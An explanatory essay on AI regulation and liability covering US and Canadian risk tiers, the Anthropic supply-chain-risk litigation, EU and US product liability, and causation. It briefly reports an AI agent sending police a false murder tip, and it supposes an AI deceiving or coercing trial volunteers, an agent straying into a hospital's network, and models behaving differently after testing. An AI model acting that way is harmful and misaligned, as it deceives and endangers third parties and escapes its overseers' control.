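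An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact has to explain why in writing to the agency's *Chief AI Officer*, the senior official responsible for its AI. But the list's opening words limit it to AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the main thing the presumption was supposed to establish. An agency could therefore argue that its ranking tool only assists recruiters, so the presumption never applied and no written explanation was required. The wording allows this reading, though it would defeat much of the purpose of the list.

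### Seven practices and who can waive them

An agency that uses high-impact AI must do seven things:

1. Test it before deployment under conditions that reflect real use.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review.
3. Monitor its performance and any harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
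6. Offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they were meeting these requirements, and an agency must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. These duties apply to the agency, but some also affect its suppliers. An agency that can't see a product's code or data must test it another way, for instance by giving the vendor test CVs and asking for the results. If the vendor refuses, the agency will find it hard to use the product lawfully.

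The Chief AI Officer, but no lower-ranking official, can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

These safeguards are reasonable, but the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency. An officer judged by how many systems are running has a reason to find that testing is an impediment. The memo sets no fines, so the main checks are OMB and public embarrassment.

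Pilot programmes are exempt from the practices without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memo doesn't say how long a pilot may last. A personnel office could rank applicants for one department for a year and call it a pilot, even though real applicants would be rejected.

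### Contract terms

A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the autumn of 2025. Contracts must bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's consent. They must also let the agency carry out the practices for high-impact uses. Agencies should favour American products. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the two memos are aimed at software used primarily for its AI, rather than software that merely includes it. The hiring tool is used primarily for its AI, but a ranking button inside an ordinary office suite is harder to classify.

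Two later sets of terms concern what a model will say or do. In December 2025, under an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI", OMB told agencies that their contracts for large language models must require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this wording can't forbid uses that the law permits.

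### What the inventories can show

Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must list its AI uses at least once a year and publish the list. JD Supra explains that under M-24-10, agencies also had to identify which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting and describe how they managed the risks of those uses. The consolidated inventory for 2024 had about 2,100 entries, and agencies classified roughly 350 of them, or one in six, as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both.

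That share is closer to the top of the European Commission's original estimate for high-risk systems than to the bottom, but the two are not really comparable because a government does more policing and makes more benefit decisions than the average company. Agencies also classify their own systems, so a low figure could mean that their AI is harmless or that they classify it leniently.

Comparing years is harder still because the definition changed. Suppose an agency reports 40 rights-impacting uses one year and 25 high-impact uses the next. It may have retired 15 systems, or decided that the outputs of 15 systems were not a principal basis for a covered decision or action. A researcher could not tell which from the totals, but could by matching individual entries across the two years and reading the published explanations for listed uses.

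Waiver counts have a similar problem, because one waiver may remove a single practice or all seven, and a certified pilot needs no waiver. An agency with no waivers could be following every rule or running most of its risky systems as pilots.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has graded automated decision systems by risk since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people. Before using such a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions. Most questions add risk points based on factors such as how hard the algorithm is to explain, how vulnerable the affected people are, how long the effects last, and whether they can be reversed. The rest award points for precautions, such as consulting outsiders and checking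 the data for bias.

The raw score is the number of risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available precaution points, it can deduct 15 percent from that score. The result determines the *impact level*.

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Publish the assessment and explain common results |
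| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Also get peer review and explain refusals |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting, hard to reverse | Also have a person make the final decision and get the approval of the department's head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | As for III, with more peer review and approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a department assesses the hiring tool. It loses points because a private vendor owns the model, because the tool processes personal information, and because a rejection affects someone's income. It does better on duration, since an applicant can try for another job next month. Say the raw score is 52 percent, an invented but plausible figure. The tool is then in Level III, and a person must make every final decision. If the department has earned 85 percent of the precaution points, the score falls to

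52 × 0.85 = 44.2 percent

which is Level II. A machine may now reject applicants without a person's direct involvement.

Rewarding departments for taking precautions is sensible, but this approach lets those precautions replace human review. If the software misreads an applicant's unusual CV, a recruiter who reads it might catch the mistake, but consulting widely and documenting the data won't help that applicant.

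Another weakness of adding up points is that a system with one very bad feature can land in a low level if it does well on everything else. Under the US memo, a significant effect on health alone is enough for high-impact status. But the US test imposes the same seven duties on a tool that screens summer interns as on one that helps decide who is detained, while Canada's levels try to separate them. In both countries, the department that wants the system also fills in the form.

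### The national security exclusion

M-25-21 does not cover AI that an agency uses as part of a *national security system*. Federal law defines these to include systems used for intelligence activities or for command and control of military forces, and systems that are an integral part of weapons. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the seven practices altogether.

The 2024 memo had the same exclusion for national security systems. OMB's (2024) summary of public comments on the draft recorded a concern that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national security purpose, and so shield AI used in law enforcement or immigration. Commenters also asked about "dual-use" systems that do both kinds of work. For example, a program that checks travellers for terrorist links might also flag people who might overstay a visa, and a student could be refused a visa as a result.

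The exclusion depends on how an agency uses AI, so it can cover a model in one office but not in another. If the Pentagon used AI to rank applicants for civilian accounting jobs, the tool would usually not be a national security system, because the broadest part of the statutory definition leaves out routine work such as personnel management. The seven practices would then apply. But the Pentagon doesn't have to publish an inventory, so an outsider would have trouble finding out that the tool existed.

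### The "supply chain risk" dispute

Purchasing rules can also classify the supplier. Two US statutes let officials exclude a company from certain government systems as a *supply chain risk*, a category Congress created to address sabotage and hidden malicious code. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, applied both statutes to Anthropic.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under a contract that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. He had also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*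 (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon argues that using an AI model means depending on its vendor, and that it could not trust Anthropic. A model is a black box, and a vendor could alter an updated version in ways that the buyer would not notice. According to the Pentagon, Anthropic had shown that it might interfere: it wanted limits beyond those in the law, its leaders had said that the military would have to call for permission to make an exception, and an executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the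 America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic replied that its limits were purely contractual. It could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not change or switch off a deployed model. The Pentagon and its contractors tested every new version. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It told officials it had no objection to the operation. It argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements.

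The cases went to two courts because the statutes send challenges to different places. Their definitions also differ.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
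| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin of the California court held that the first statute concerns covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon had never documented a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute, and the day after the designation one of its negotiators wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin did not question the Pentagon's freedom to buy from another supplier.

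In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result under the second statute, holding that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk that the statute covered. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two judges had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the lack of trust in the vendor could be reason enough for the finding. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

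The second statute's broader wording may explain part of the disagreement. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The Pentagon's worry about updates is serious, because a model can behave well in tests and badly afterwards. But this is true of every supplier's models, so it can't explain why only one supplier got the label. The remaining explanation is the Pentagon's judgment of this company's intentions. Officials may have good reasons for that judgment, and courts are poorly placed to second-guess it during a war. But other suppliers will find it hard to predict as a legal trigger. They can measure their training compute or look up a list of uses, but they can't easily tell in advance which negotiating position will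 make them a security risk. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, makes this complaint about the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

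If the hiring tool runs on Claude, the current rulings would require the software company to replace the model before selling the tool for use on the Pentagon's systems. The company could still sell the same tool to the Department of Energy, because the California court found the order to stop using Anthropic's products unlawful there. A defence contractor could also use the tool to recruit its own accountants. Hegseth's February announcement would have forbidden that, but the government later conceded that no statute gave him that power.

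## Liability based on defect, fault or intent

Liability law applies after someone has been harmed, when a court decides whether a particular company must pay. It doesn't depend on a list of risky systems, so it can cover a system that no legislator thought of.

To compare the legal tests, suppose an app uses a general-purpose model to help people with diabetes follow their insulin plans. A man in Munich photographs a note on which his doctor has written "6,5 units", with a German decimal comma. The app misses the comma and tells him to inject 65 units, and he ends up in intensive care.

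### Defect, carelessness and intent

*Strict liability* makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. When the harm comes from a product, the injured person usually still has to show that the product was defective. A company is liable for *negligence* only if it was careless, and under an intent test only if it meant to bring about a forbidden result.

| Test | What the injured person must show | The insulin app |
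| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict product liability | A defect, an injury and a causal link | Very likely liable |
| Negligence | Carelessness, an injury and a causal link | Liable if a careful company would have tested decimal commas |
| Intent | That the company aimed at the forbidden result | Not liable |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote a well-known formula for carelessness, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm. Say that testing the app on German number formats costs €20,000, and that skipping the test leaves a 1 in 50 chance of a €2 million injury. The expected loss is €40,000, so skipping the test is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is only €10,000, so the company has behaved reasonably and the patient gets no compensation.

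Under strict liability the company owes €2 million in both cases. It still wouldn't spend €20,000 on a test to avoid an expected loss of €10,000. But it has to count that €10,000 when it decides whether to sell the app in Germany at all, while a company facing only negligence claims can ignore it.

Negligence can be hard to prove against an AI developer. ChatGPT told a journalist about a made-up embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him, partly because he had not shown that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would.

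Strict liability also has a stronger form that does not require a defect. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state bill that would treat the most advanced AI models the same way. The bill covers only catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

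### The EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

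Information does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The case concerned an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain, when it should have been minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

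If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider would probably cite that case. The injured user could reply that her complaint is about the software that produced the advice, and that the software is a product. Her argument seems better, at least for the insulin app, which people buy to get a correct dose. It is weaker for a general chatbot that repeats a newspaper's mistake.

#### When software is defective

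A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or if it falls short of safety rules set by law. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, its ability to keep learning after sale, its cybersecurity and the needs of its intended users. They also consider mandatory safety requirements, so a breach of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can help a claimant. A safer version released later does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

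This test gives a company less control than the AI Act's test of intended purpose. A provider that writes "not for medical use" in its terms may keep its system out of the high-risk tier, but a court can still ask whether people would foreseeably use it to calculate a dose. The directive also bars companies from excluding this liability by contract.

A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states can withhold this defence in some cases. It would not help with the comma, because an ordinary test would have found it. The defence could matter more if a model behaved in a way that no test had produced. The company would argue that the flaw was undiscoverable, while the claimant would argue that everyone knew such models behave unpredictably. The directive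 doesn't define how specific the knowledge has to be.

Companies can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after sale, unless it came from software, an update or a missing security update within their control. This exception makes sense for products that change every few weeks.

#### Which losses count, and who pays

People can claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they did not use professionally. The new rules drop the €500 minimum for property damage and the option for member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries.

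Under the directive, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. The applicant whom the hiring tool unfairly ranked 212th therefore has no claim, although the AI Act classes that tool as high-risk. Only natural persons can claim, so a business would have to rely on its contracts or on national law if an AI agent wiped its customer records.

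The Munich patient can sue the app's maker, and also the developer of the general-purpose model if a defect in the model made the app defective. Each liable company owes him the full amount, and the companies can divide it among themselves. If the app's maker is outside the EU, he can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The European Parliament notes in its summary that online platforms can be liable too.

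### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have kept national fault rules but made them easier to use, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and by presuming a causal link in some cases. The rejected applicant could have benefited, because the proposal was not limited to injury, property damage and data loss.

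In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and said it would assess whether to propose something else. Incidents with AI agents have since revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls for a law. For now, claims based on fault depend on 27 sets of national rules.

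### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and it generally applies strict liability to products but not to services. A patient whose surgeon makes a mistake has to prove negligence, while one whose pacemaker fails may only have to prove a defect. Courts developed this distinction for physical goods, and a chatbot doesn't fit well into either category.

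*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known test. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, started using the Character.AI app shortly after he turned 14, talked to its characters at length, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defectively designed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

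On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide go ahead. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims concerned flaws in the app itself rather than "ideas or expressions within the app", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

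The line she drew resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, and a character's opinion about death is clearly an idea. A chatbot that stays in a romantic role when a child mentions suicide is harder to classify, because its words harm the child but the company's training and instructions made those words likely. Treating every harmful sentence as expression would limit product liability to little more than menus and settings, while treating every sentence as a design choice would leave the exception with nothing to cover.

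The ruling has limited weight. Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, because no one had yet presented evidence. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

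Courts have also disagreed about whether similar software is a product. In 2023 a California state judge refused to treat social media apps as products but allowed negligence claims against their makers. A federal judge in the same state, handling related cases, assessed the apps feature by feature and treated some features as products.

A legislature could settle the question by statute. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) designates frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. Claimants would still have to prove a defect, which the institute's bill on catastrophic harm does not require.

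### Texas and the company's intent

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bases several of its prohibitions on intent. It bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

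Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 15 percent of women. The impact ratio is 0.5, well below the usual warning level of 0.8. In Texas, the state would also need evidence of intent, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer women. The law would probably not cover a companion chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself if the company had only wanted to keep him talking.

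Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so victims can't sue under it. A company has 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a fixable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an unfixable one. The money goes to the state, so the act works more like a short list of bans than a system of compensation.

An honest company can comply with an intent test without auditing anything, because it already knows what it meant to do. But a company that never checks its results is in a safer legal position than one that finds a disparity and keeps selling. An AI agent can also do damage that nobody intended. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main US hacking law also requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University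 of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might leave nobody to hold responsible.

### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated. Suppose instead that officers had arrested a man because of the tip and he had lost his job.

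The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. The arrested man would find that difficult, since he would have to show that Anthropic had been careless in how it ran its agent, and he has no access to its records. Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

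- The SAFE AI Act draft, which Hashim and colleagues describe, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Nobody intended the tip, so the man would probably have a claim.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. It would probably help him too.
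- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill concerns hacking. It would impose civil and criminal liability on the developers and operators of AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A false tip is not hacking, so he would get nothing.
- A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. He would presumably still have to show carelessness.

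The SAFE AI Act reverses the Texas rule by making the developer liable when intent is absent. Much will depend on whose intent counts. If a user tells an agent to test a client's network and it strays into a hospital's, nobody intended that and the rule fits well. If the user orders the agent to attack the hospital, the user intended the action but the developer did not. The developer would be liable for every successful misuse of its model if its own intent counts, but if the user's intent counts, the hospital would have to pursue a criminal who probably can't pay.

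The sponsors also propose civil penalties for violating the act's safety requirements, according to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Unlike liability to third parties, a penalty can apply when nobody has been hurt.

### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it has met a set standard. Texas offers one to a company that finds a violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk framework or a similar one. Under one proposal discussed on Hyperdimensional, companies or a standards body would write best practices for security and risk, and any company that met them would get "effective safe harbor from liability".

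If meeting a standard fully protected companies from liability, they would know in advance what they had to do and would have a strong reason to adopt the standard. But a company that had met it would gain little from doing more, even if it knew of a danger the standard missed. Such a complete safe harbour gives up liability's main advantage, which is that it makes companies use what they know about their own products. A weaker version, in which meeting the standard is only evidence of reasonable care, keeps some of that advantage but gives companies less certainty.

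An Illinois bill backed by OpenAI, SB 3444, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability if the model helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify for this safe harbour, the developer would need to have published safety, security and transparency reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so ordinary carelessness would not make it liable. Because the protection starts at 100 victims, a careless developer could owe damages for seriously injuring 99 people but not for injuring 100.

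Safe harbours also affect insurance. The Institute for Law & AI points out in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that companies have no reason to insure against harms they will never have to pay for. If the law requires insurance anyway, premiums stop reflecting the risk.

### Weil's case for liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his main statement of the case, Weil argues that stronger liability could achieve much of what legislators now expect from thresholds. The paper starts from the premise that AI developers impose risks on people who have no contract with them, and don't bear the full cost. Developers also know more than a regulator does about those risks and how to reduce them. If they had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would look for the best precautions themselves, and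 nobody would have to specify in advance which models were dangerous.

Weil argues that negligence liability is not enough for advanced AI because courts look at whether a developer took particular precautions, and nobody yet knows a set of precautions that makes advanced AI safe. A developer could take every precaution a court would think to require and still release a very dangerous system. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

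Critics say strict liability would hold back useful products. A LawAI commentary replies that it would only "make AI developers pay for the harm they cause", so a system that does more good than harm would still be worth building. This is a good answer if the developer collects most of the benefit, but a cheap medical chatbot may be worth far more to its users than they pay for it. A company that bore all the chatbot's costs but earned a fraction of its value might withdraw it. Kahn adds that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to run the service itself.

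#### Harms too large to compensate

Damages only weakly deter a company from risking harm that exceeds what it owns. If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But a developer worth $50 billion can pay at most that much, so its expected payment is $5 million, or 0.5% of the expected harm. A severe enough catastrophe may also leave no court able to order payment.

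Weil calls such risks *uninsurable* and would make companies pay for them through *punitive damages*, which are awards beyond the victim's actual loss. Courts would add these in smaller cases where the company could easily have caused much worse harm. He imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough volunteers for a risky drug trial, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. The injured volunteers can be compensated, but the system might have done far more damage in another setting.

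If *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the part of the loss that the company could never pay, and *q* the chance that a smaller case comes up and succeeds, the punitive damages in that case should be

*D* = *pL* ÷ *q*

With the numbers above, *pL* is about $995 million. If *q* is 10 percent, *D* is about $10 billion. Before the release, the company then faces an expected cost close to the full $1 billion, and gains by making the model safer.

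Nobody knows the probability *p*, and a jury that overestimates it tenfold will set damages ten times too high. A regulator who picks a compute threshold also has to guess at the danger, but that guess does not make one company liable for $10 billion. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but most states would probably need new legislation to do so.

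A company could also lower *q* without lowering *p*, for instance by training its model to avoid small, embarrassing harms without addressing the larger danger. Weil would therefore concentrate punitive damages on cases where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This requires a court to understand why the model misbehaved, and it requires a small case to come first. The real tip to the Philadelphia police may have been a useful warning, but it caused no loss, so there was no victim to sue. Weil accepts that other policies must supplement liability if catastrophes can occur without smaller, compensable harms before them.

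#### Companies that cannot pay

A start-up worth $2 billion could not pay the $10 billion in punitive damages. With *q* at 10 percent, its expected payment would be about $200 million, a fifth of the expected harm. It would have less reason to be careful than the larger company, even though its model would be just as dangerous.

Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed to its lack of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Families had brought multiple lawsuits against it, CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will look for a buyer and close the platform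 if it can't find one. Lawsuits may have helped push a risky product off the market, which is one purpose of liability, but anyone with an unpaid claim now has to share whatever is left with the other creditors.

Weil replies that developers should have to buy liability insurance before training or releasing a dangerous model. An insurer with billions at stake would inspect the model and charge more for poor safeguards or refuse to cover it. The threat of damages would then affect the company while it could still change its plans. Insurers would have to price a risk with almost no history of claims, and they too can go bankrupt, so the cover could not extend to the very largest harms.

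An insurance requirement also needs rules for which developers must buy coverage and how much. Weil proposes that the amount increase with a model's potential for harm, as measured by tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model solves 46 of 100 hacking tasks, its developer would need to know whether the requirement starts at 40 or 50, and who runs the test.

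## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

A developer or its insurer normally pays only if the AI system caused the harm. Courts split causation into *factual causation*, meaning the harm would not have happened without the system, and *legal causation*, meaning the link between the system and the harm is close enough to hold someone responsible.

The app that misread "6,5 units" is a factual cause of the Munich patient's overdose, because without it he would have injected 6.5 units. If his doctor had written "65" by mistake, the patient would have taken the same overdose with or without the app, so the app would not be a factual cause, even if it was badly built.

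If a burglar empties the patient's flat while he is in intensive care, the app is a factual cause of the burglary too, since the patient would otherwise have been at home. But a court is very unlikely to make the app's maker pay for it, because burglary isn't one of the dangers that make a dosing error wrong. Courts typically look at whether the harm was foreseeable and whether somebody else's decision came in between, which very often happens with AI.

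### A tool that raises the risk by half

The overdose is an easy case because a single mistake explains it. Other tools make a common harm more frequent. Suppose a second dosing app sometimes recommends slightly too much insulin. This year, 150 of its 10,000 users have a severe attack of low blood sugar, compared with the 100 who would have had one without the app. The 150 users' medical records look alike, so they don't show whose attack the app caused.

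If *R* is the risk with the tool divided by the risk without it, the chance that the tool caused any one case is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R* = (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

In a US civil court, a claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely true than not. Each of the 150 claimants has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the app, so all of them lose, including the 50 it did harm. The table shows the results at higher risks if each injury costs €20,000.

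| Injuries with the app | *R* | Chance that the app caused any one | Result | Harm the app caused | Company pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 1.5 | 33.3% | All lose | €1 million | Nothing |
| 200 | 2 | 50% | All lose | €2 million | Nothing |
| 201 | 2.01 | 50.2% | All win | €2.02 million | €4.02 million |

To show that an app more likely than not caused an injury, a claimant must show that it more than doubled the risk. If 100 people would have been injured anyway and 200 are injured with the app, the chance that it caused any given injury is only even, and the company pays nothing. With one more injury, the company pays for all 201, although it caused only 101. A company whose app raises the risk by half pays nothing either, so damages give it no reason to fix the app.

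A court could instead award each of the 150 claimants a third of her loss. The company would then pay €1 million, equal to the harm it caused. But 100 people would get money for injuries the app didn't cause, and the other 50 would get only a third of their losses. Courts do something like this in only a few kinds of case.

The formula also assumes that the app never prevents an injury, which is doubtful for a dosing app. Suppose it prevents 30 of the original 100 attacks and causes 80 new ones. The total is still 150 and *R* is still 1.5, but the app caused 80 of the 150, or 53 percent. Every claimant should then win, but you could not tell this from the overall figures.

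Better evidence about each person avoids both problems. If the app keeps a log of its recommendations, the log may show that it gave one claimant too high a dose and another the right one. That could separate the 50 from the 100, which statistics can't do. In this respect, AI products are easier to judge than a chemical in the water supply, which leaves no such record, although the company usually has the log.

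### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products still requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. National law sets the standard of proof, and many member states require a high degree of probability rather than just more than 50%. The directive eases the burden of proof in two ways.

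One is disclosure. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile its data into new documents, and the court can require a form that a layperson can follow. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. The company can ask for evidence too, such as the readings from the patient's glucose meter.

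The other is a set of presumptions, all of which the company can rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The app's maker withholds its log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The app lacks a log that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | A photographed "6,5" becomes 65 |
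| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | The causal link | A dosing error, then very low blood sugar |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or link is likely | The defect, the link or both | The model gives a wrong dose and nobody can find out why |

The first three presumptions cover only the defect, so a company that hides its log does not automatically lose on causation. The law firm Freshfields points out that it is also unclear when a company counts as having failed to disclose. For example, handing over four million lines of unsorted records might or might not be enough.

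The second presumption makes the AI Act's risk tiers matter in private lawsuits. The Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. If a provider wrongly decides that its system is not high-risk, and so builds no log, a court may later presume that the product was defective.

The fifth was written with AI in mind. According to the European Union's preamble, a claimant suing over an AI system need not explain how the system works or how its workings make the causal link hard to prove. The claimant must argue that proving the case is excessively difficult, and show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

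None of this clearly helps the 150 users of the second app. The fifth presumption probably doesn't apply, because one chance in three is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. It is more useful to people who cannot get good evidence than to people with good evidence that the chance is one third. The fourth is more promising, because low blood sugar is consistent with a dosing defect. But the preamble describes damage "typically caused by" the defect, and two thirds of these attacks had another cause. If a court followed the article's wording instead of the preamble's, it would presume that the defect harmed the 150, and the company would try to rebut that with the same statistics.

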